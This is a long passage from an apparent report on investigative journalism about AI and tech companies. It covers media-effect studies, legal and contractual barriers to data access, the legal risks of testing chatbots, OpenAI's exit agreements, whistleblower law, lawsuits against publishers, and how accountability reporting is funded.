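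The worst abuses might both attract reporters and provoke resistance from shareholders. To deal with this, Dyck and colleagues used the holdings of the Hermitage Fund, which gave foreign reporters detailed research on misconduct at companies it held shares in. The fund's holdings at the end of 1998, before nearly all the incidents, helped predict which incidents got foreign coverage. Coverage that could be traced to these holdings still made a reversal more likely.

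This is the least convincing of the three designs, because Hermitage sued companies and organised other shareholders as well as talking to reporters. The fund's head said it had lost 31 of 32 lawsuits, so the courts probably didn't force many reversals, but its other pressure may have contributed. The result also depends heavily on only 17 incidents with foreign coverage.

Dyck and colleagues warn against applying their estimates elsewhere. Russian companies badly needed foreign money after the country's 1998 default and had little experience of handling the press. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Zingales's summary of the published article, adds that coverage works only when the conduct breaks widely accepted norms. Even in Russia, a regulator or politician had to step in for about half of the reversals.

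### Whether the results carry over to AI

These studies are good evidence that publicity can change how companies behave, but their percentages can't be applied to AI companies. Heese and Johnson could count violations because inspectors visit factories and check them against written rules. Many AI harms have no agreed definition and no inspector checking for them, so researchers often have to count them from news reports.

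Counting harms from news reports can make a successful intervention look like a failure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the recorded risk from self-driving cars in the six months before and after 17 events, including fatal crashes and regulators' decisions. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, the risk recorded in the AI Incident Database rose because news coverage surged, although Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero in official records. The analysis also had no comparison group, so it could not have established the cause of even a clear change.

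News reports are also an unreliable measure of how companies respond. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that journalists often describe a promised fix in the same words as a completed one. Journalists also rarely write about a company that does nothing. Richards and colleagues compared similar AI incidents with and without a response, but nearly all the incidents had reached the database through the media, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without publicity.

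The results should carry over best where AI most resembles the industries in these studies. For example, driverless cars have crash reports, known mileage and a regulator that can order a recall, and business customers can compare face analysis products and switch suppliers. But parents selected for investigation by a welfare model can't choose another benefits agency, and people who confide in a chatbot usually have nothing like a union to bargain for them. If Johnson is right about why workplaces improved, publicity will do much less for these two groups.

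Publicity may also lead companies to fix only the problems that reporters examine. The face analysis companies named in the 2018 audit improved at classifying men and women on one set of photographs. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. This shows that a serious problem remained in one task after a well-publicised finding about another. It does not prove that the named companies fixed only what the researchers had tested, because most of the algorithms came from companies that the audit had not named.

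Johnson's draft contains some evidence against this worry. Nearby workplaces reduced other violations at least as much as the ones a press release described. But those employers knew that an inspector might check any rule, whereas an AI company may reasonably expect outsiders to repeat only the test that made the news.

To study this in AI, researchers could test many products, tell every company its results, publish the results for a randomly chosen half first, and then retest all the products with new inputs. If 30 percent of companies would fix a fault after a private warning and 60 percent after publication, the researchers would need about 42 products in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Face recognition has enough vendors for such a study, but the leading chatbots come from only a handful of companies. Delaying publication would also leave some users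 unaware of a known fault, which may be hard to justify if the fault is dangerous.

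## Legal, technical and contractual limits on what reporters can see

Reporters usually need data that AI companies keep private, as do researchers who want to test whether publicity changes AI products. Companies say that disclosure would compromise users' privacy, help people abuse their systems, and let competitors copy them. These can be good reasons to withhold some information, but companies also give them in cases where the arguments are weak.

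### Trade secrets in government files

Reporters can use a records request to get a private company's information only if a government holds a copy. Even then, the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. To decide whether information was confidential, courts used to ask whether disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, in a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for food stamp data. Information can now count as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. To withhold the information, an agency must still show that it can foresee harm from the release.

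*The Washington Post* encountered this exemption when it sued NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, for details missing from the agency's public crash data. Tesla asked the judge to keep those details secret. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports that Tesla argued competitors could use them to assess each version of its software and perhaps work out how many crashes involved each one.

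The judge ruled in March 2026 that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's software versions and its written descriptions of crashes. The *Post* had pointed out that drivers can see some of this information on their phones or touchscreens, but the judge held that this didn't make the combined data public. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) explains that the other carmakers did worse because NHTSA had relied mainly on their requests for confidentiality, which did not prove that they normally kept the information private.

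Two questions remained open. NHTSA had not shown that it would harm Tesla to reveal whether its cars were operating in the conditions they were designed for. The judge also wanted to know more about drivers' privacy before deciding whether crash locations should be released, but thought the privacy interest was slight because the spreadsheet alone identifies nobody.

Tesla's argument that disclosure would help competitors succeeded in court, but much of the harm it fears would come from people comparing its products. If one version of Full Self-Driving crashes more often than the previous one, both a rival and a Tesla owner deciding whether to turn the system on could use that fact. The argument is stronger for engineering details that would help a rival build a similar system.

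Tesla routinely asks NHTSA to keep crash data confidential. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 crashes, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight. The judge in the *Post*'s case found that NHTSA had granted nearly all of Tesla's requests, and counted this in Tesla's favour because the company had come to rely on it. An agency that routinely grants confidentiality therefore makes it harder for reporters to challenge it later.

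Governments also withhold information about their own AI. The publisher Tax Analysts sued the US tax agency for the "data cards" on its AI models. The agency invoked an exemption for law enforcement techniques, and in October 2026 a judge ruled partly for each side, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*. Withholding a card is reasonable if it would show tax cheats how to avoid an audit, but that reason would not justify hiding what a model is for or whether anyone has tested it for bias.

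Reporters can get further by requesting simpler documents before data or code. GIJN's *Holding the Power of Big Tech Accountable* recommends starting with contracts, impact assessments and user manuals, which often reveal a system's rules and thresholds. The Spanish newspaper *El Confidencial* obtained the formula that Catalan prisons used to predict reoffending, according to GIJN's *AI Accountability Reporting Guide*. Persistence sometimes works too, and Rotterdam eventually released its working welfare model. In the Tesla cases, *The Wall Street Journal* used crash reports from individual states to fill in some of the missing descriptions.

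### The 2025 changes to crash reporting

NHTSA changed its reporting order in June 2025. Reuters had reported a few months earlier that a team preparing for the second Trump administration wanted to scrap the programme altogether, so reporters lost less than they might have. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) set these rules:

| | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
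| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Driver-assistance crash in which the only trigger was a towed vehicle | Report required | No report |
| Minor damage by a driverless car | Report on any damage | Report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the car hit something or crashed alone |
| Details a company can claim as confidential | Software version, operating conditions, written description | The same |

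The amendment did not create Tesla's redactions, since companies could already claim those three details as confidential, but it did make trends harder to follow. If reported driver-assistance crashes fell after June 2025, the towing rule could explain some of the drop. A reporter could correct for this by removing the older crashes that would no longer qualify, but NHTSA also changed the fields in its data files, so the older and newer data don't match exactly. Consumer Reports (2025), an American product-testing organisation, complained that the changes did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

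NHTSA defends the changes on the grounds that minor collisions take up staff time and rarely lead to an investigation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency estimates that the changes cut the reporting work for all companies from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. It also rejected a request to collect total mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Reporters therefore still lack the most important denominator for calculating crash rates.

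Each of the 110 companies NHTSA expects to cover would still spend about 175 hours a year on reporting. A robotaxi company already knows its mileage, so adding one monthly total would take little work. It would take more work for a carmaker that doesn't collect data from its customers' cars. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give the public another chance to ask for mileage data.

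### Platform data after CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle let people search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how many likes, shares and comments each had received. Facebook bought it in 2016 and gave newsrooms free access. In 2020 Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* used it to publish daily lists of the Facebook links with the most engagement. Right-wing commentators often dominated these lists. Facebook's managers objected that engagement did not show how many people had seen a post.

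Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, included view counts, but most reporters could not use it. Researchers have to apply for access and must belong to a university or a non-profit research organisation, which excludes commercial newspapers. Privacy was a weak reason for keeping newspapers out, because CrowdTangle had covered only public posts.

Meta has a better privacy argument for restricting access to people's personal feeds. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data that an academic's quiz app had collected on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app. But Facebook also cited privacy to stop research that posed much less risk. In August 2021 it suspended the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension to share the political advertisements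 they saw. Facebook pointed to a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the FTC's acting head of consumer protection replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Reporters can also scrape data, which means collecting it from web pages with a program. Platforms usually forbid this in their terms of service. X's terms from November 2024 claim damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects beyond a daily limit. X had already sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that used scraped posts in its research on hate speech. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was much more concerned about the group's speech than about how it collected data (Fortune, 2024). The ruling helps researchers whom a platform is trying to silence, but it doesn't give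 everyone a right to scrape.

The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to open some data to researchers. Article 40 provides two kinds of access:

- **Non-public data**, such as the results of a platform's internal experiments. A national regulator must approve each researcher, who has to belong to an organisation whose main purpose is research. Applications opened in October 2025.
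- **Publicly accessible data**, such as public posts and their view counts. Researchers at non-profit bodies can qualify without belonging to a research organisation. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or children.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't mention journalists. A reporter at a commercial newspaper would struggle to meet its requirement of independence from commercial interests, and can't get non-public data without joining a research organisation's project. A reporter at a non-profit newsroom has a reasonable case for access to public data if the platform accepts the story as research. The law also doesn't cover welfare models or driving software, and it covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very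 large platform or search engine.

Even eligible researchers have had trouble getting data from platforms. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, including by banning scraping.

Reporters can avoid depending on the platform by asking users for their own data. GIJN's guide points out that Google and TikTok let people download their records in a standard format, so a newsroom can combine records from many users. Bloomberg used records from ride-hailing drivers in New York to show when Uber and Lyft had locked them out of their apps. The Markup paid a panel of Facebook users to share their feeds and found in January 2021 that Facebook was still recommending political groups after promising to stop. Volunteers may differ from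 other users, though, and their downloads can include messages from friends who never agreed to take part.

Legislators can also force companies to publish information. A New York law requires social media companies to disclose how they handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X sued to block it, but a federal judge dismissed the suit in August 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump-appointed judge unravels Elon Musk's bid to keep X's secrets hidden* (2026).

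### When a test could be a crime

Many scripted tests break a website's terms, for example by using an invented name or age. For years American reporters also had to worry that this was a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who uses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and some prosecutors argued that breaking a site's terms counted as exceeding access.

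*Sandvig v. Barr* challenged this reading. The original plaintiffs included academics who wanted to create fake job seekers and employers to test recruitment sites for discrimination, and First Look Media, the publisher of The Intercept at the time. In March 2020 Judge John Bates ruled that breaking the terms of a public website was not, by itself, a crime under the act. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced prosecution, without deciding whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such tests. His ruling did not bind other courts.

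The Supreme Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a licence plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not broken the act, because it concerns which parts of a computer people may enter, not why they enter them.

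This reading protects a reporter who looks at information open to any user, even if the site's operator disapproves of the purpose. However, the court did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorized, or whether a written rule can too. A reporter who opens an account under a false age gets past the technical barrier but breaks the written rule, and so still faces some legal risk.

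Companies can also sue for breach of contract, whether or not the conduct is a crime. In 2022 an appeals court sided with hiQ, a data company, finding that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

A company can often stop outside testing of its system by closing the tester's account. In January 2024 the film artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus published images from Midjourney, an AI image generator, that closely resembled frames from well-known films. Midjourney had banned Southen during the testing, then banned the new accounts he opened to continue it. The next month OpenAI accused *The New York Times*, which was suing it over copyright, of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI was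 referring to prompts that made ChatGPT reproduce articles, and said that using them broke its terms.

Companies need to ban fake accounts and hostile prompts, since a reporter posing as a teenager can look much like a fraudster doing the same, but they could make exceptions for honest testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, follow basic precautions and report dangerous flaws before publishing them. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

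Until companies agree to this, reporters can reduce the risk by using their own accounts and photographs, as the Reuters team did with Grok, or by deleting what they create, as ProPublica did with its housing ads. They can also limit themselves to collecting what any customer would see. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism gathered thousands of price quotes from the ride-hailing app Grab and found that the app always added a surge fee meant for heavy traffic, according to GIJN's reporting guide.

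### Answers that can't be repeated

A reporter with legal permission to test a chatbot may still be unable to repeat a result. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. One different pick early in a reply can change the answer. The reply can also depend on the user's age setting, country and earlier chats, on hidden instructions from the company, and on which of several versions the company is testing that day.

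A chatbot that gives dangerous advice one time in ten will usually look safe to anyone who asks only once. So a company that calls a story false because it tried the published prompt once and got a safe answer has very little evidence for its claim.

Models also change without notice. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the paper's first draft, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98 percent to 2 percent, but every number in the test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, tried numbers that were not prime and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The two versions could therefore both have been bad at the task, with no loss of ability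 between them, even though a user would have got opposite answers three months apart.

Developers can often choose a dated version of a model, which makes a test easier to repeat. But the ordinary product may behave differently because it adds its own instructions and filters. Companies also eventually withdraw old versions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a reporter can no longer check in the app how that model would respond to a user like Adam Raine.

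Reporters can best protect a finding against later changes to the product by keeping good records, ideally including a screen recording, the settings used and the results of colleagues who ran the same test elsewhere on the same day. If the answer later changes, nobody can repeat the finding, but readers can still see from the records what the product did on that date. Models that people can download and run themselves avoid this problem, since the company can't alter a copy that someone else holds.

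### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts may prevent employees who know how a system works from talking about it. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many this was worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

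The story came out days after two leading safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity that he said was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents contained a provision allowing this, said he was embarrassed by it, and claimed not to have known about it.

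On 22 May Piper published a second article based on company documents. Altman's signature appeared on papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. The signature made his denial much harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause. The documents also showed OpenAI pressuring departing employees to sign. At least two had only seven days to decide, and when one asked for more time to find a lawyer, the company warned that not signing could affect their equity.

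The next day OpenAI began writing to former employees to say that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticising the company, unless the ban was mutual, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

Vox deserves most of the credit for this reversal. OpenAI had used the terms for years and gave them up within a week of the first article. Employees who spoke out or leaked documents took much of the risk. The threat may have worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, because employees could not know that it wouldn't.

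OpenAI could reasonably protect its code and research from competitors, but a lifelong ban on criticism goes much further, since it covers opinions and already public facts. Lifting the ban left ordinary confidentiality duties in place, so a former employee could now criticize the company but might still be sued for giving a reporter an internal memo that supported the criticism. In July 2024 whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. The company said its policies protected their right to do so.

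### Whom whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of companies that train the largest AI models. Since January 2026, these companies may not punish those employees for warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, or use a contract to stop them. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings and tell anyone who uses it what is being done in response.

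These protections are narrow:

- They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team, or a moderator who works for a contractor, generally doesn't qualify.
- The danger must arise from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself.
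- They don't cover going to a reporter.

SB 53 would therefore probably not protect an OpenAI employee who raised concerns about a chatbot's replies to suicidal teenagers, although California's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct to the authorities. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover a wider range of dangers and legal violations, and employees could not waive its protections. But it too would protect reports to officials and managers, not to the press.

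The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who go public if they have already reported a breach and the authorities failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself.

Whistleblower laws that don't protect disclosures to the press still help reporters indirectly. An official complaint can lead to an investigation whose findings become public, as happened with the documents Frances Haugen took from Facebook. Companies have a fair reason to prefer official complaints, because a regulator can study a security flaw without revealing it to attackers. But if the regulator does nothing, employees have to choose between staying silent and taking a legal risk.

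### X and Media Matters

In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning American media watchdog, published screenshots of advertisements for IBM, Apple and other companies beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several large advertisers stopped spending. X sued within days in a federal court in Texas. X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) accused the group of having "knowingly and maliciously manufactured" the images.

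X alleged that Media Matters had produced the screenshots by using an account that followed only extremists and large brands, and refreshing the page until the brands' advertisements appeared beside extremist posts. It did not claim that the screenshots were forged, but said that no other user had seen the IBM, Comcast or Oracle advertisements beside those posts.

Meta later made a similar objection to the tests of its chatbots, and much the same answer applies. An article implying that such pairings were common would have misled advertisers, but X's chief executive had told brands that the platform protected them from appearing next to such material. X could have responded with its own figures instead of suing.

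The lawsuit has already lasted three years:

- **August 2024:** Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss it. He rejected the group's argument that it could not be liable for a truthful report, according to Scarcella, in *Media Matters must face X's lawsuit over report about ads*.
- **July 2025:** An appeals court told O'Connor to look again at whether the case belonged in California.
- **December 2025:** Another appeals court let X continue related lawsuits in Ireland and Singapore, because Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them. The group said it had spent millions of dollars on the dispute, as Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reported.
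- **April 2026:** Media Matters had to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer (2026), in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).
- **July 2026:** The two sides were still exchanging evidence, five months after the date set for trial. O'Connor's court ordered X to hand over posts it had deleted, according to Mealey's' *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (2026).

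No court has decided whether the article was misleading. The order on editorial information may still discourage other publishers, because sources are less likely to talk to a newsroom that might have to give its records to the company they work for.

The choice of court seems to have mattered a great deal. Breyer quickly dismissed X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California, where defendants can use a state law that lets judges throw out weak claims aimed at public speech and make the losing company pay legal costs. Texas has a similar law, but the federal appeals court that covers the state doesn't let defendants use it in federal cases.

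Media Matters also had to fight the FTC, which demanded its records. A judge blocked the demand, and in May 2026 the commission withdrew it and agreed not to issue a similar one, according to Media Matters (2026).

### Palantir and Republik

Palantir, an American data analysis company, sought a counterstatement from the Swiss magazine *Republik*, which had reported on its attempts to win Swiss government customers. It did not sue for defamation or seek damages. Swiss law lets anyone directly affected by a factual statement in the media ask the publisher to print a short reply, and a court can order the publisher to print one if it refuses. Palantir told heise online, for the article *Palantir vs. the "Republik"*, that it respected press freedom and wanted the public to have balanced information.

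A right of reply is milder than a claim for damages, and readers can benefit from hearing a company's side. But Palantir made 23 requests, and a small magazine that had to print that many corrections in a company's own words would lose some control over what it publishes.

On 12 June 2026, Zurich's commercial court rejected 22 of Palantir's 23 requests for a reply, according to Techdirt's *Thin-Skinned Palantir Loses Its Bid To Bully A Swiss Magazine*. *Republik* had to print one short reply, disputing a statement that Palantir had originally developed its Foundry software for American counter-insurgency operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. Palantir welcomed the court's confirmation that it had a right to reply.

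The court ordered Palantir to pay 95 percent of the SFr9,000 court costs and SFr9,900 towards *Republik*'s legal expenses (Swissinfo, 2026). A Swiss court can grant a counterstatement without deciding which side's version is true, so the order to print a reply does not mean that the magazine was wrong about Foundry.

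## Who pays for this reporting and whether it can last

*Republik* recovered part of its legal expenses from Palantir, but no court reimburses a publisher for the cost of an investigation. The publisher has to pay reporters for months of work before it knows whether there is a story. If there is one, rivals can report the findings within minutes, because copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. Most of the people who benefit also never pay the publisher. Swedish parents gained when the benefits agency stopped using its fraud model, whether or not they had ever bought *Svenska Dagbladet*.

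### What an investigation costs and what it returns

The economist James Hamilton quantified this problem in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). One of his examples, which he summarised for Nieman Reports, is "Deadly Force", a 1998 *Washington Post* series. Its reporters found that police in Washington, D.C., shot and killed more people per resident than police in other large American cities. The department then tightened its rules on firing at people in cars and gave officers more training.

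Hamilton's calculation has four steps:

1. At least nine people worked on the series for about eight months. Using the newspaper's pay scale, he put the cost at $487,000 in 2013 dollars.
2. Police killed 12 people in 1998 and four in 1999, so he counted eight deaths averted. American regulators valued a life at $9.2 million, a figure based on the extra pay that workers demand for riskier jobs. Eight lives came to $73.6 million.
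3. He subtracted about $4.2 million that the police spent on the extra training, which left $69.4 million.
4. Dividing this by the cost of the series gives a little over $140 in benefits for each dollar the newspaper spent, in the first year alone.

The second step is the weakest, because Hamilton credits the series with the whole fall in deaths. 1998 may have been an unusually bad year. The department also had a new chief, Charles Ramsey, who had taken over several months before the series ran and might have changed the rules anyway. But the return stays high even if the series prevented only some of the eight deaths:

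| Deaths the series prevented | Benefit after training costs | Return per dollar of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $69.4 million | $143 |
| 4 | $32.6 million | $67 |
| 1 | $5.0 million | $10 |

Hamilton also picked a series that won a Pulitzer Prize. If only one investigation in 20 did as well as "Deadly Force", and the other 19 cost the same and achieved nothing, the average return would be about $7 per dollar. The public would still benefit, but the newspaper receives almost none of that return. The *Post* would have needed nearly 4,900 new subscribers, each bringing in $100 a year, to recover its costs within a year. Hamilton told the American Press Institute that the benefits go to many people "who may never subscribe".

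His method is hard to apply to AI because it requires a count of the harms that a story prevented. Nobody knows, for example, how many wrongful arrests Detroit's new police rules have prevented. Settlements can't replace this count, because they don't measure the return to society. The $17.1 billion that Meta may pay the states would be a transfer from a company to governments, so dividing it by the cost of the Facebook Files would not give that return.

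Newsrooms seldom publish what an AI investigation cost, though some have disclosed how long it took. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years requesting records and negotiating over Rotterdam's welfare model, and *Handelsblatt*'s team spent six months on the Tesla Files. The budget of The Markup, the non-profit newsroom that tested New York's business chatbot, gives a rough idea of the cost. It had 28 employees and $5 million in donations in April 2024, according to Axios' *California news nonprofit CalMatters acquires tech news nonprofit The Markup* (2024). If the $5 million was for one year, it came to about $179,000 per employee, including offices, software and fundraising.

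At that rate, three people working for six months would cost about $270,000, which is within the $200,000 to $300,000 that many investigative stories cost, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2017). A two-year project can cost far more, although reporters usually work on other stories while they wait for an agency to answer.

### Newsrooms that pay their own way

The Clearview story, the Facebook Files and the leaked Meta chatbot rules all came from large commercial newsrooms. *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* rely heavily on subscriptions. Reuters sells its stories to other news outlets, so it earns money from some of the republishing that hurts a newspaper. Newsrooms this large can also absorb the cost of a failed investigation or a lawsuit.

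*The Washington Post* is large too, but by 2026 it had lost money for years. That February it announced it would cut a third of all its staff. More than 300 of the newsroom's roughly 800 journalists would lose their jobs, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff* (Tobitt, 2026). The media newsletter Status reported that the cuts included about three-quarters of the 20-person team covering the technology industry.

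The cuts matter for reporting on AI because the *Post* counted Tesla crashes, reviewed police use of facial recognition and sued for NHTSA's missing crash data. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff that technology and "revelatory investigations" would remain priorities. He may mean it, but a team of about five can't cover what a team of 20 did. The reporter who covered Amazon also lost their job. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the *Post*, but the newspaper cut nearly every news department, so the layoff doesn't necessarily mean he wanted less coverage of the company.

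In October the *Post* announced another 118 layoffs, but these were at its printing plant (Katz, 2026, *Washington Post to Lay Off 118 Workers in Printing Plant Relocation*). By November it was close to breaking even after losing "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" (quoted in Deck, 2026, *The Washington Post nears breakeven*). A smaller newspaper that covers its costs may produce more investigations over ten years than a larger one that depends on its owner's willingness to cover losses. Whether the *Post* investigates AI will depend on which reporters it kept.

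Local newsrooms have declined for much longer. Newspaper jobs in the United States had fallen from 365,460 in 2005 to 91,550, according to figures from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school published in Fortune (2025). A year later, 238 counties had no professional local news source, 26 more than the year before, according to Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Medill also identified 287 local news start-ups between 2022 and 2026. However, nearly three newspapers a week closed over the past year (Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026)) and 136 closed the year before, so the losses in two years roughly equal all the start-ups.

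Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) estimates that the United States has the equivalent of 7.8 local journalists for every 100,000 residents, compared with about 40 in 2002. At that rate, a county of 50,000 people would have about four. They have to cover schools, courts, elections and weather, and are unlikely to spend months on a records request about software the sheriff uses.

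National newspapers can't easily replace local reporting, because thousands of police forces, school districts and welfare offices buy AI systems separately. A local station in Atlanta aired the first video of a Waymo car passing a school bus, and another in Austin obtained the school district's footage. In a county without reporters, the same video might have stayed on a parent's phone. Companies may also behave worse there, since Heese and colleagues found that workplace violations rose after local newspapers closed.

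### Donations and grants

Julia Angwin and Nabiha Syed launched The Markup in 2020 to investigate technology companies. It published its data and code with many of its stories. It carried no advertisements because they often track readers. This policy was consistent with its reporting on privacy, but it deprived The Markup of a common source of income.

In April 2024 CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom that covers California, announced it would take over The Markup. CalMatters paid no purchase price, and the two combined their bank accounts and cut no jobs. Neil Chase, who runs CalMatters, told Nieman Lab that both organisations would have been all right alone (*Seeking “innovative,” “stable,” and “interested”*, 2024). They had mostly different donors, so the merged newsroom could approach both groups, and it needed only one payroll department. By December the merged newsroom had three times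 as many reporters as The Markup had on its own, according to The Markup's *Our Real-World Impact In 2024* (2024).

The Markup continued reporting on AI after its merger with CalMatters, and its reporters were still covering New York's chatbot in 2026, almost two years after they first tested it. But a merger only reduces overheads, and the combined newsroom still depends on donors. In 2022, foundations provided half of CalMatters' revenue, major donors 42 percent, and members 5 percent. If two or three foundations stop funding technology reporting, thousands of readers giving $10 a month may not be enough to replace them.

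Other funders pay for particular reporters or projects. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, for example, gives journalists grants and training to investigate AI systems. Such grants suit an investigation that needs travel, data or a specialist for a few months. They are less useful for holding a company to its promises, because someone has to be available to retest the system long after the grant ends. A newsroom also needs a lawyer and an editor between projects, and few donors want to pay for them.

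### Conflicts of interest

News organisations now do business with many of the AI companies they investigate. By January 2025 OpenAI had ties to 19 publishers and journalism organisations, including the Associated Press, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*, according to Nieman Lab (2025). Under a licensing agreement, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles. A publisher that depends on those payments has a reason to report on the company less critically.

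Such deals haven't stopped some of the toughest reporting on OpenAI. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, and the *Journal* later revealed that OpenAI had not told the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Vox's owner announced its own agreement a week after Kelsey Piper's second article on OpenAI's exit contracts. But these cases can't show how many stories editors elsewhere quietly dropped.

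The *Post* also has a technology agreement, which Murray defended in November 2026. Minutes later he announced that the newspaper was joining SPUR, a coalition of publishers writing shared standards for how AI systems use journalism, and said solo deals "have not helped the industry" (White (2026), in *Washington Post Joins Spur and Nears Breakeven*). Collective terms could make it harder for a company to punish one newspaper for a hostile story, though they would not remove the financial tie.

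*The New York Times* has the opposite interest. It is suing OpenAI over copyright and accuses AI companies of trying to "free-ride on The Times's massive investment in its journalism", as quoted by the Free Speech Center. The newspaper could benefit if the public and the courts thought badly of OpenAI, and its reporters have published some of the most damaging stories about ChatGPT.

How much the owner's lawsuit should worry a reader depends on the evidence in each story. Adam Raine's parents filed parts of his chats in court, and OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The lawsuit has little bearing on facts like these. It matters more when a story relies on unnamed employees, because readers have to trust the newspaper's choice of whom to believe.

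AI companies also give money to journalism directly. OpenAI paid for four new local newsrooms run by Axios. With Microsoft, it put up $10 million for large city newsrooms, half of it as credits for the companies' AI products, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). In July 2026, OpenAI renewed its support for the American Journalism Project, which funds local non-profit newsrooms, with $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years (Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026).

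More than 50 newsrooms belong to that project. If they shared the money equally, each would get at most $80,000 a year, more than a third of it in credits. That is useful to a small newsroom but hardly enough to buy its loyalty. Tom Rubin, who runs OpenAI's content partnerships, told Axios that the company supports these projects because they show that its technology can benefit society. OpenAI gets that demonstration in return for its support, which helps explain why so much of the money goes to using AI rather than investigating it.

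The funding may not last either. Google and Facebook each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, and Facebook, now Meta, later ended most of its arrangements, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A newsroom that hires reporters with this money may have to lay them off when a company changes its strategy.

Even Medill, which produced the figures on local news, has a tie to OpenAI. The company is giving more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions to students and staff at Medill and another journalism school (OpenAI (2026)). This gives Medill no obvious reason to misreport the number of newspapers.

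### The Tarbell fellows

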